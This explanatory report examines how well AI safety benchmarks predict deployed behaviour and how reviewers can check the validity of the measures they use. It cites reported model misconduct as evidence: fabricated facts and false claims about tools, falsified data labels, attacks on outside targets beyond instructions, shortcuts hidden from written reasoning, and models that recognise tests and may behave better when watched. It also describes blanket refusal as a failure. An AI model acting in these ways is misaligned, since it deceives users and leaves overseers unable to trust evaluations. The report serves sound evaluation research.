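A prediction test compares a model's benchmark score with what the model later does for its users, whereas correlations between benchmarks, or between the items inside one, only compare test answers with each other. A researcher derives a forecast from the score, waits until the model is in use, and counts how often the predicted behaviour occurs. The researcher should make the forecast before anyone looks at the outcome, and it should be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that nothing will change.

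### Forecasts from real conversations

Developers can run such tests more easily than others because they hold the usage records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. A judge model labelled these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, the same judge labelled real replies from the new model.

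The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before the release in March 2026. In April, after the release, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the revised forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
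|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the jump in false claims about tools. But its forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The previous model's rate would have been a more accurate forecast.

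The simulation's forecasts beat the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but were no better on average under the registered scoring rule (p = 0.66). They did better among behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the no-change assumption for eight of 11.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates over three releases, on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with observed rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

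The study also tested the kind of benchmark that OpenAI publishes in its system cards, made up of production prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the benchmark covered a behaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The benchmark score changed in the same direction as the real rate in seven of these cases, and the simulation did so in 12. Three of the benchmark's six misses were on extremism, where its failure rate stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison, but they give little reason to treat a change in the benchmark score as a forecast of real behaviour.

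Converting benchmark scores into expected rates worked unevenly. For non-violent wrongdoing, the converted score implied 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, the simulation forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. The conversion used a line fitted to only three earlier releases, so its instability is unsurprising. The simulation was more accurate than the converted scores in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the benchmark estimates after seeing the outcomes.

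To find the source of the simulation's errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the period when it was in use and compared the results with its real replies. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked contributed less to the errors.

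An accurate forecast here shows only that the failure rate the judge finds before release predicts the rate it finds afterwards. If the judge misses subtle harassment, it misses it both times, and the forecast still looks accurate. The data also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and software that calls the model directly. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

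OpenAI acknowledges in a blog post that outside evaluators usually can't run this test, because companies cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

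### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A benchmark can contain as many prompts about extremism as about sex, even though users ask about one far more often than the other. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment for this:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-Bench and prevalences from WildChat. The last column below shows their results, recalculated from the numbers in the same row.

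| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079 = 0.0015 for violence and 0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.0090 for sexual content, so the printed results for these two categories are wrong. The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, which produce results of 0.0115 and 0.0012. The table in the main text seems to list both the refusal rates and the results under the wrong categories.

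The slip matters because the main text uses violence as its example of high exposure. Users are exposed to sexual content about six or ten times as often as violence, depending on which set of refusal rates is used. The correction does not undermine the general argument that two categories with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in how often users receive a harmful answer.

The weighting assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as it fails on benchmark prompts in the same category. This is doubtful because benchmark authors write prompts that a model should refuse, while a sexual request in WildChat might be mild or permitted. WildChat's users may also differ from those of the product in question, and Yu and colleagues warn about this kind of sampling bias. Their results are therefore best treated as forecasts that still need to be checked against observed failures.

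The formula also leaves out severity, so mild and severe failures still count equally. Yu and colleagues try to add severity in a second example, an estimate of a medium-sized platform's yearly liability for copyright violations. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6 per cent by the share of queries that resemble jailbreaks (1 per cent), the chance that a violation leads to litigation (0.2 per cent), 3.65 million queries a year, and a typical court award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

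Some of these inputs are very rough. No estimate existed of how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so the calculation assumes that all of them do. The $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the average award, which is higher because a few awards are huge. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that the paper reports, the average is about 13 times larger, and the yearly liability rises to about $180,000. Yu and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, and it has the merit of making each assumption visible.

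Weighting by exposure can also change what a score describes. In their small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often (12.5 per cent) in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of harm was still about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation assigned 59 per cent of use to ChatGPT and 3 per cent to Claude. A public health agency might want that figure, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two models.

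### Planting a fault and looking for it

Counting detected cases works poorly for deception, since a model that deceives its judges is never counted. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new research papers, notes that behavioural tests and direct questioning become unreliable if a model can consistently mislead evaluators about its goals. Researchers can get around this by testing a measure on models they already know to be faulty or sound. In a known-group test, they train one copy of a model to have a hidden fault, leave another copy without it, and check whether the measure distinguishes them. They need to know how often it detects the fault and how often it wrongly flags sound copies.

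In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would reward, even when users would not want that. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

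Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true detection rate between about 20 and 99 per cent. All four examined the same model, so even a precise rate would apply to only one planted objective. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, later gave an AI agent the same task. It found the objective in 13 per cent of its investigations, and the rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers pooled findings from many investigations.

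In a July 2026 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Alexa Pan argued that the detection rate of alignment assessments is poorly established. Without knowing that rate, an assessor can't tell how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a hidden fault. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent for a new model before the assessment, and that the assessment never flags a sound model. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent if the assessment catches 90 per cent of faults, but only to about 9 per cent if it catches 13 per cent.

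A real assessment may have a higher detection rate than an exercise because it combines many methods and takes longer. Its rate may also be lower, since participants in an exercise have good reason to expect a fault, and researchers may plant faults that are cruder than those that arise in ordinary training. Testing the full assessment on a varied set of faulty and sound models would help to settle this, if the assessors did not know which were which.

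*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute, calls misalignment evaluations "still nascent". It points out that they must determine whether a model will misbehave, whereas capability tests measure only what it can do.

In OpenAI's study of simulated conversations, Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real replies for new kinds of misalignment and found none. They concluded that any new kind occurs in at most about three in 100,000 replies, assuming that their automated audit would catch every kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Their evidence for this assumption, which they call limited, is that the audit would have caught one fault, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1 was released. They could measure the audit's sensitivity directly by planting faults of different kinds and frequencies in the sample.

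Comparing ordinary models can sometimes partly validate a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The test can evidently detect falsification. Astra may have falsified less often because it is more honest than Sol, or because it recognised that it was being tested.

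### When a model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can recognise tests by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The answer was yes for at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but for only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The simulations' resemblance to real use is perhaps a stronger argument for the method than its forecasts are.

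A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while taking it. Across 15 tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Nearly all those mentions came from one sabotage test, which accounted for well over half the runs and had a rate of 43.7 per cent. The rate was zero in eight of the other tests, so the average is a poor guide to the rate in any single test.

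A low misbehaviour score is weaker evidence that a model will behave well outside the benchmark if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40 per cent of the runs, the measured rate will be 3 per cent. An analyst who knew which runs the model had recognised could exclude them and recover the 5 per cent, but usually the only clue is what the model writes in its reasoning.

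OpenAI tried a version of this correction for Astra. The company re-ran 54,218 of its employees' past tasks in Codex, its coding agent, with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol.

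That result suggests that stated recognition doesn't explain the whole improvement. It can't rule out unstated recognition, and the AI publication Transformer points out that Astra puts less into words than its predecessors, so its true rate of recognition may be higher. OpenAI gives more weight to another check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell simulated runs from the original ones. Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time; a rate of 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, though Astra may notice things that Sol does not.

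Apollo was more cautious about its own tests, saying that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Its reasons were that testing lasted only three days and that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent when the model reasoned at maximum length. Apollo's conclusion applies equally to the 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs.

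A high score can also be hard to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered that they might be. If it attacks only targets it recognises as fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

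But UK AISI does not treat this as an excuse. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that says "this is only a test" may therefore be mistaken and do real damage as a result.

The same uncertainty affects a test that OpenAI uses as evidence of Astra's alignment. Agents work on very difficult hacking problems, and the answer is on a nearby vulnerable service that they are not authorised to attack. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether good behaviour on this test is valid evidence of alignment. OpenAI reports that Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible. It also says that evaluations in which models reason about their grading or monitoring can be treated like ones the model saw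 during training. On that view, researchers should report the rate of such reasoning next to the score and discount the score accordingly.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. TheZvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's model recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessors, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Person-fit statistics only partly address the problem.

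Written reasoning can also mislead when researchers use it to measure misbehaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have overestimated the improvement, because the training had partly taught the model not to mention shortcuts. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

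## How to find unvalidated measures in published studies

To find out how often safety papers adopt a measure without evidence that it suits their claims, reviewers would have to read a sample of papers that adopt existing measures, record why each paper chose them, and look for relevant evidence that the papers don't mention. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction (HCI) have done much of this for questionnaires, and the procedure below adapts their methods.

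### Choosing the papers

Reviewers should define which papers to include precisely enough that another team would list the same ones. One workable definition is every paper at six named conferences in 2025 and 2026 that reports a score on an existing safety measure to support a claim about a model or technique. Requiring a claim excludes papers that only mention a benchmark in passing.

Keyword searches find too many papers. When Chu and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for work on hallucination, they got about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the topic only as background, so they switched to four curated lists of safety papers on GitHub. Such lists save time but favour well-known work, so a review that relies on them should limit its conclusions to that work.

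If the population is too large to read in full, reviewers can draw a random sample. Flake and colleagues drew 39 articles from one year of a psychology journal, keeping the journal's three sections in proportion. Hutchinson and colleagues took 100 papers each from natural language processing and computer vision. Equal groups make the fields easier to compare, but if one field publishes more than the other, reviewers need to weight an overall average by each field's share of the papers.

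Sampling papers at random, rather than benchmarks, weights each measure by how often papers use it. If half of all safety papers use the same three benchmarks, about half of the sample will too. Reviewers can search for validation evidence on those benchmarks once and reuse the results.

### Listing each measure with its claim

Flake and colleagues found an average of 20 measures per article, so coding all of them would take a long time. Goos, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting*, coded only the measures used in each study's main analysis. Safety reviewers could similarly code only the measures that support a claim in the abstract or conclusion.

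For each measure, reviewers should copy out the claim and note the benchmark's version, the metric, the judge, the prompts and the models tested. The claim "our method raises the refusal rate on HarmBench" needs less evidence than "our method makes models safer", even if both papers report the same number.

Reviewers should also note any changes to the measure. *Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research* (2024) examined 60 HCI papers and found that when researchers used a published questionnaire, they reported adapting it in 34 per cent of cases. Of the 33 papers with an adapted questionnaire, 21 reported no check of its quality.

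A paper can justify one measure but not another. In the same review, 12 papers gave a reason for every questionnaire, 15 for some and 33 for none. A safety review that counts papers therefore needs a rule for mixed cases, such as coding only the measure behind the main claim. If it counts measures instead, its margin of error must reflect that measures in the same paper often share a justification.

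### A codebook

The coder first copies the authors' stated reason word for word, then opens the citations and assigns one of these codes:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| No reason | The paper names the measure and gives no reason for choosing it |
| Prior use only | The only reason is that the measure is popular, standard or used in earlier studies |
| Other reason only | The reason is cost, availability, comparability or apparent relevance |
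| Citation without a test | The paper calls the measure valid or reliable, but the cited source contains no test |
| Evidence for a different use | The paper reports or cites a test, but of another version, judge, type of model or claim |
| Evidence for the present use | The paper reports or cites a test that matches how it uses the measure |

If several codes apply, the coder uses the one lowest in the table. For example, a paper that follows earlier work and also checks its judge against human labels would get "evidence for the present use" if the check bears on the claim.

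Evidence against a measure needs a separate yes-or-no entry, because the same measure can have evidence both for and against it. For BBQ, the coder would enter "yes" and cite the finding by Desai and colleagues that its accuracy scores track reasoning more closely than other bias scores. The entry should include the date of the evidence, because a 2026 test can cast doubt on a 2023 paper's conclusion without showing that its choice of measure was unreasonable at the time.

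Two rules in the codebook can change the results considerably, and the first defines what counts as a test. Bean and colleagues accepted a reasoned argument as validity evidence, but this codebook would put most such arguments under "other reason only".

A review's results can depend on what it counts as validity evidence, as an example from health research shows. An early review of questionnaires about health workers' use of research reported that only two had construct validity. *A systematic review of the psychometric properties of self-report research utilization measures* later found validity evidence for all but 12 (20 per cent) of the questionnaires it examined. It attributes the more positive result partly to counting every relevant finding, including those not labelled as validity evidence in the original studies.

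The second rule sets how closely a validation test must match the measure's present use. If any newer model counts as a different use, almost no safety measure will have evidence for its present use, because developers release models so often. If the type of model doesn't matter, evidence from 2021 will count for models that behave quite differently. It is probably best to record which part differs (items, scoring, judge, models or claim) and report results under both a strict and a lenient rule.

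Diddee and colleagues built BenchBrowser, a tool that could help with this judgement. It searches more than 20 benchmark collections for items that match a use described in ordinary language. When they changed a query from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of matching items dropped sharply. Evidence about a "programming" score may therefore have little bearing on Go. An automated judge considered about 56 per cent of the tool's results relevant for specific applications, compared with 89 per cent for broad topics.

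### Coding a real paper

The paper by Chu and colleagues on the quality and popularity of safety benchmarks is good to practise on. It measures computer code and researchers' choices rather than models' behaviour, but the same questions apply.

| Measure | Claim it supports | Stated reason | First code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from Pylint, a program that checks code | Researchers do not favour benchmarks with better code | One of "two popular static analysis tools" | Prior use only |
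| Citations per day | Researchers favour benchmarks by prominent authors | No central record of benchmark use | Other reason only |
| Better result of two attempts to run the code | 39 per cent of benchmarks run without changes | "as the previous work" | Prior use only |
| Rating of the installation guide | 16 per cent of benchmarks have a flawless guide | Guides affect users' success | Other reason only |

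These codes are provisional until the coder has read the cited sources and the appendices. If the "previous work" only counted attempts the same way, the third code stays. If it tested whether the better of two attempts predicts other users' success, the code changes to one of the two evidence codes.

The claim about code quality shows why the table needs a column for claims. Pylint scores were unrelated to citations, but this supports the claim only if the scores reflect aspects of quality that researchers could notice and reward. A poor measure of quality would also tend to be unrelated to citations.

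For a paper that scores TruthfulQA answers with BLEU, such as *No One Size Fits All*, Reiter's review would be evidence for a different use of BLEU. If the paper does not cite the review, the coder should record the review as a search result and leave the code for the paper's own justification unchanged.

### Following citations and searching for tests

Researchers who review questionnaires differ in what they infer from a citation. Flake and colleagues recorded whether each scale had a citation, and took its presence to suggest earlier validity evidence. The 2024 HCI review also recorded citations, but labelled scales that had one "cited" rather than "validated" because its coders had not checked the sources.

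Goos and colleagues examined 77 measures from well-known psychology experiments and their replications, and recorded each measure's source separately from the evidence of its quality. The original articles named a source for 97 per cent of the measures but gave earlier evidence of quality for only 24 per cent of the 38 to which that question applied. A review that counts citations as validation could therefore greatly overstate how much evidence articles provide.

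A study may cite earlier evidence for a measure without checking the measure on its own data. *Outcome indicators used in recovery college effectiveness studies*, a review of mental-health research, found that 15 of 22 articles cited earlier evidence or identifiable validation studies, while only two calculated reliability from their own data. In a safety paper, the equivalent check might compare the judge's labels with human labels on answers from the models under test.

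Some citations lead to a paper that only used the measure and cites another paper that did the same. Reviewers should follow the chain until they reach a test of the measure or the paper that introduced it. The chain may also lead to a different version of the measure. *How Do We Evaluate Experiences in Immersive Environments?* (Li, He and Kristensson, 2026) describes questionnaires about virtual reality as often modified, inconsistently cited or combined in improvised ways.

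The authors may also have left out good evidence, so reviewers need to search for it. *Scoping Review*, which covers measures of children's aggression, searched titles and abstracts for the name of each measure together with any word beginning with "psychometric", "reliab" or "valid". *Challenges in Survey Research* (2019) describes a similar search by software engineers who needed a questionnaire about emotions. Some candidate questionnaires had no validation study beyond the paper that introduced them. The researchers chose SPANE, which had nine large validation studies from different countries, and kept its wording unchanged.

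The other main method is to check everything that cites the paper that introduced the measure. *Current Conceptualization and Operationalization of Adolescents' Social Capital* did this for 20 questionnaires, whose papers had 647 citations in total. Only two of the questionnaires appeared in later studies that included validation.

*Insights from using an outcomes measurement properties search filter* (Santos, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on six health-research tools. The filter was a set of terms for searching PubMed, a medical database, for tests of measures.

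| Search method | Records found | Relevant articles | Average share of relevant articles found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and filter | 500 | 54 | 93.3% |
| Tool name and filter, then reference lists | 1,882 | 56 | 96.7% |
| Papers citing the introducing paper | 2,340 | 49 | 85.9% |

The shares are somewhat too high, because they leave out articles that none of the methods found. Citation searching missed nine articles that the filter and reference lists had found. Five of these articles cited a different paper about the tool, and the other four were missed because of gaps in the citation databases.

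A broader filter finds more relevant studies, but its results take longer to check. According to *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*, one such filter finds 97.4 per cent of relevant studies, but only 4.4 per cent of its results are relevant, so a reviewer would have to read about 23 records to find each relevant one.

These filters were built for medical databases, and AI researchers use different terms for their tests. A search for studies that test TruthfulQA's validity should include terms such as "label errors", "shortcut", "contamination" and "human agreement" as well as "validity". It should also cover blogs, where Turner published his method for guessing TruthfulQA answers. Short names can bring up irrelevant results. For example, a search for "BBQ" will return results about barbecue unless the reviewers add the benchmark's full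 title or its authors' names.

A coder can also miss validation evidence by reading only part of a paper. Flake and colleagues coded only the Method sections, and acknowledge that they missed relevant correlations in the Results sections. Safety researchers often put their checks of a judge in an appendix.

### Checking that coders agree

At least two people should code the same papers independently and compare their answers only afterwards. They should first try the codebook on papers outside the sample. For the 2024 HCI review, three researchers tried a draft on small sets of papers, and two then coded 72 papers. Each new coder first completed five of them. Agreement between coders, measured by kappa, averaged 0.80.

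The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Different ways of calculating chance agreement can give very different results. Bean and colleagues assumed that coders answering at random would choose each option equally often. The question of whether authors had assessed their benchmark's validity had three options, so chance agreement was 0.333. Observed agreement was 0.537, so kappa was (0.537 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.31.

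Cohen's version, the best known, estimates chance agreement from how often each coder used each answer. If nearly every answer is "yes", chance agreement is high and kappa can be low even when the coders rarely disagree. Chu and colleagues' ratings of installation guides are an example. Their statistics are consistent with two raters judging 24 guides, both saying "yes" to 21 and "no" to one, and disagreeing about two. Observed agreement was 0.92, but Cohen's chance agreement was 0.84, so kappa was only 0.47. The equal-chance method gives 0.83, and a third statistic, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.90.

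All three figures describe the same ratings, so the reviewers should choose a statistic beforehand and publish the counts for each pair of answers. They should also report agreement for each question, not just the average. If agreement on "prior use only" is low, the coders should rewrite its definition and code the papers again.

Some disagreements between reviewers will remain. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed how machine-learning papers support claims that a new algorithm works. They assigned two reviewers to each paper, added a third if the two disagreed, and allowed "I can't tell" as an answer. They still excluded two of 123 papers because the reviewers could not reach a conclusion. In a safety review, keeping such papers in the total and reporting them as unclear would be better, since badly explained measures are part of what is being studied.

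Coders may also judge a paper by its reputation. In blind coding, an assistant removes the paper's title and its authors' names and institutions, and replaces the benchmark's name with a label. The coder then sees only the stated reason for using the benchmark, so a laboratory's fame can't influence the judgment. A second coder can judge the validation studies without knowing which papers cited them. Blinding will sometimes fail, because a specialist can recognise TruthfulQA from a single question, but it takes little work for the first step.

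### Correcting for automated coding errors

A language model can screen thousands of abstracts, but it will wrongly exclude some papers. Bean and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's screening against human decisions on 50 articles. The model included ten articles, of which eight were relevant (80 per cent precision), and missed one of the nine relevant articles (89 per cent recall).

The recall figure depends on only nine relevant articles, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 57 to 98 per cent. One wrong exclusion in 40 suggests that about 40 of the 1,667 articles the model excluded in the full review were relevant, but the true number could easily be below ten or above 200. Reviewers could narrow this range by reading a few hundred of the excluded abstracts.

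A model can also assign the codes. The reviewers can then correct the totals with Rogan and Gladen's method, as they would correct a safety judge's totals. For each code, they need to estimate the model's sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) from papers that people have coded carefully.

**An invented example.** Suppose that a coder, human or automated, labels 140 of 200 randomly chosen safety papers "prior use only". The estimate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 63 to 76 per cent. If the coder has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, its false positive rate is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is:

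(0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71

The correction is small because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If 143 papers truly rely only on prior use, the coder finds about 129 of them and wrongly adds about 11 of the other 57, for a total of 140. The same error rates could change the conclusion if the observed share were lower. If the coder had labelled only 40 papers "prior use only", the corrected estimate would be zero, because a coder with a specificity of 0.8 would wrongly label about 40 of the 200 papers even if none of them relied only on prior use.

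The interval also widens to about 62 to 80 per cent if the error rates are known exactly. If the reviewers estimated them from a separate set of 50 true cases and 50 others, the interval is about 58 to 85 per cent. In this example, checking more papers by hand would narrow the interval more than having the model code thousands more.

A model's error rates may need to be measured separately for each kind of paper, just as a judge's error rates need to be measured separately for each system it scores. For example, the model may detect "following previous work" in conference papers but miss less direct wording in a company's system card.

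### Unreported, untested and invalid

A count of 140 papers that cite only prior use describes how authors justify their measures. It doesn't show that 140 papers used bad measures, or even untested ones. What the reviewers can conclude depends on how far they have looked:

| What the reviewers did | What they can conclude |
|---|---|
| Read the paper and its appendices and found no evidence | The paper does not report a test |
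| Also searched elsewhere and found nothing | They found no test for this use |
| Also asked the measure's creators and the paper's authors, who said they had run none | The measure is probably untested for this use |
| Found a sound test for the same use with a poor result | There is evidence that the measure is invalid for this use |

Suppose the reviewers in the invented example search for tests of the measures in the 140 papers. They might find that 35 papers used a measure that someone had already tested successfully for the same purpose, and simply didn't cite the evidence. For another 30 papers, they might find no test of any kind.

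A validation test may exist even when a search finds none. Santos and colleagues found no relevant article for four of their 31 tools. For three of the four, the original study was in a book or an online report outside the databases, so the team could not use it to find later papers that cited it.

An untested measure may still be sound. If a developer hides a password in a prompt and counts how often the model repeats it exactly, they need little further evidence to support a claim about that password, but much more to claim that the model keeps users' secrets.

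Reported tests can make measures look better than they are, because authors may leave out poor results. Goos and colleagues cite research that found that published values of a common reliability statistic cluster at 0.70, the usual threshold for an acceptable result, with few just below it. Reviewers of safety studies could look for a similar cluster in the agreement rates that authors report for their judges.

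If the item-level data are public, reviewers can run some of the missing tests themselves. Goos and colleagues did this for questionnaires in their sample and found that some passed statistical checks, but rarely in every laboratory that had used them. Reviewers of safety papers could start with the most widely used measures for which they found no test, because each result would be relevant to many papers.

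## What guidelines and regulators require

Researchers and companies have published detailed advice on how to show that a safety benchmark measures what it should, but nobody has to follow it. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, but it describes this duty in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code.

### Checklists from researchers

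In 2024, Anka Reuel's team published BetterBench, an early set of criteria. Bean and colleagues describe it as a collection of best practices for a benchmark's whole lifecycle, but they still found it difficult to identify concrete practices that give a benchmark high construct validity. They ended their own review with eight checklists.

Under the first checklist, authors should define the property precisely, say which aspects they leave out, and score any sub-components separately. Other checklists cover testing whether the answer format affects scores, reporting uncertainty for every main score, and finding out whether models fail for the intended reason. Authors could complete the checklist headed "Justify construct validity" without running an experiment, because they need only explain why they chose the tasks and metrics, describe the practical relevance of both, compare the benchmark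 with similar ones, and discuss limitations.

The checklist on reused datasets comes closest to a rule about prior use. Researchers who adapt an older benchmark should report its strengths and weaknesses, compare scores on the old and new versions, and explain how their changes improve validity. This helps people who build a new benchmark from old items, but a researcher who runs HarmBench unchanged because other studies use it has no changes to explain. Bean and colleagues suggest that people can also use the checklists to assess existing benchmarks.

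Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations drawn from risk management and measurement theory, and call for more evidence from outside the test. They want developers to say whose values inform their judgements of harm, check invented prompts against real use, and ask affected communities whether the scenarios match harms they experience. They also suggest adding a safety margin when turning a benchmark score into an estimate of risk, as engineers do when they multiply an expected load by a safety factor.

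Their advice on margins treats a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use, which is doubtful. Benchmark authors often choose hard cases, so a model may fail less often outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. A developer needs data from real use to know whether a benchmark overstates or understates the risk.

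### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives recommendations based on the company's experience of building safety tests. It starts from the premise that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including the severity of that harm, rather than a measure of specific capabilities.

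Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company wants developers to begin with three steps: define what they want to measure before testing, validate AI judges against human judgement, and report uncertainty. The table compares this advice with the two academic checklists.

| Request | Bean and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Precise definition, with exclusions and sub-components | Working definition of each harm, and whose values it reflects | Question defined before testing |
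| Reason for the choice | Rationale linking tasks and metrics to the definition | Link between the score and real-world safety; basis for severity levels | Metric that captures the behaviour to prevent |
| Validity evidence | Error analysis; effect of format; comparison with similar benchmarks | Comparison with real use and with affected people's experience | Agreement between AI judges and human experts |
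| Uncertainty | Estimates for all main scores | Estimates and safety margins | Statistical uncertainty |
| Disclosure | Completed checklist, with reasons for skipped items | Blind spots; exact versions of models, prompts and judges | Test configuration |

Anthropic's three first steps are a sensible minimum, but a developer could take all of them and still have a poor measure. For example, even with a perfect judge and narrow error bars, scores on HarmBench's copyright items might depend on what a model has memorised.

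Business Standard reports that Anthropic also distinguishes observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which examine whether an intervention changed the behaviour. The claim that a new safety technique works is causal, so a paper presenting one needs the same model's scores with and without the technique.

### How a validity requirement changes a metric

Anthropic's main example is a test about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every related question would have an excellent refusal rate, but it would not support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. Anthropic calls this refusal to engage a failure in itself.

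Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 messages from people in crisis asking about self-harm methods and 100 harmless questions about subjects such as suicide prevention research. Model A replies "I can't help with that" to all 200. Model B gives dangerous details in three of the crisis conversations, refuses curtly in five, and in the other 92 withholds the details, responds sympathetically and suggests where to find help. It also refuses two of the harmless questions.

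| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous details withheld | 100% | 97% |
| Appropriate response to a person in crisis | 0% | 92% |
| Harmless questions refused | 100% | 2% |

Model A does better on the first metric and much worse on the other two. The first metric is still worth reporting on its own, because three dangerous answers in 100 is a serious fault that averaging the metrics could hide.

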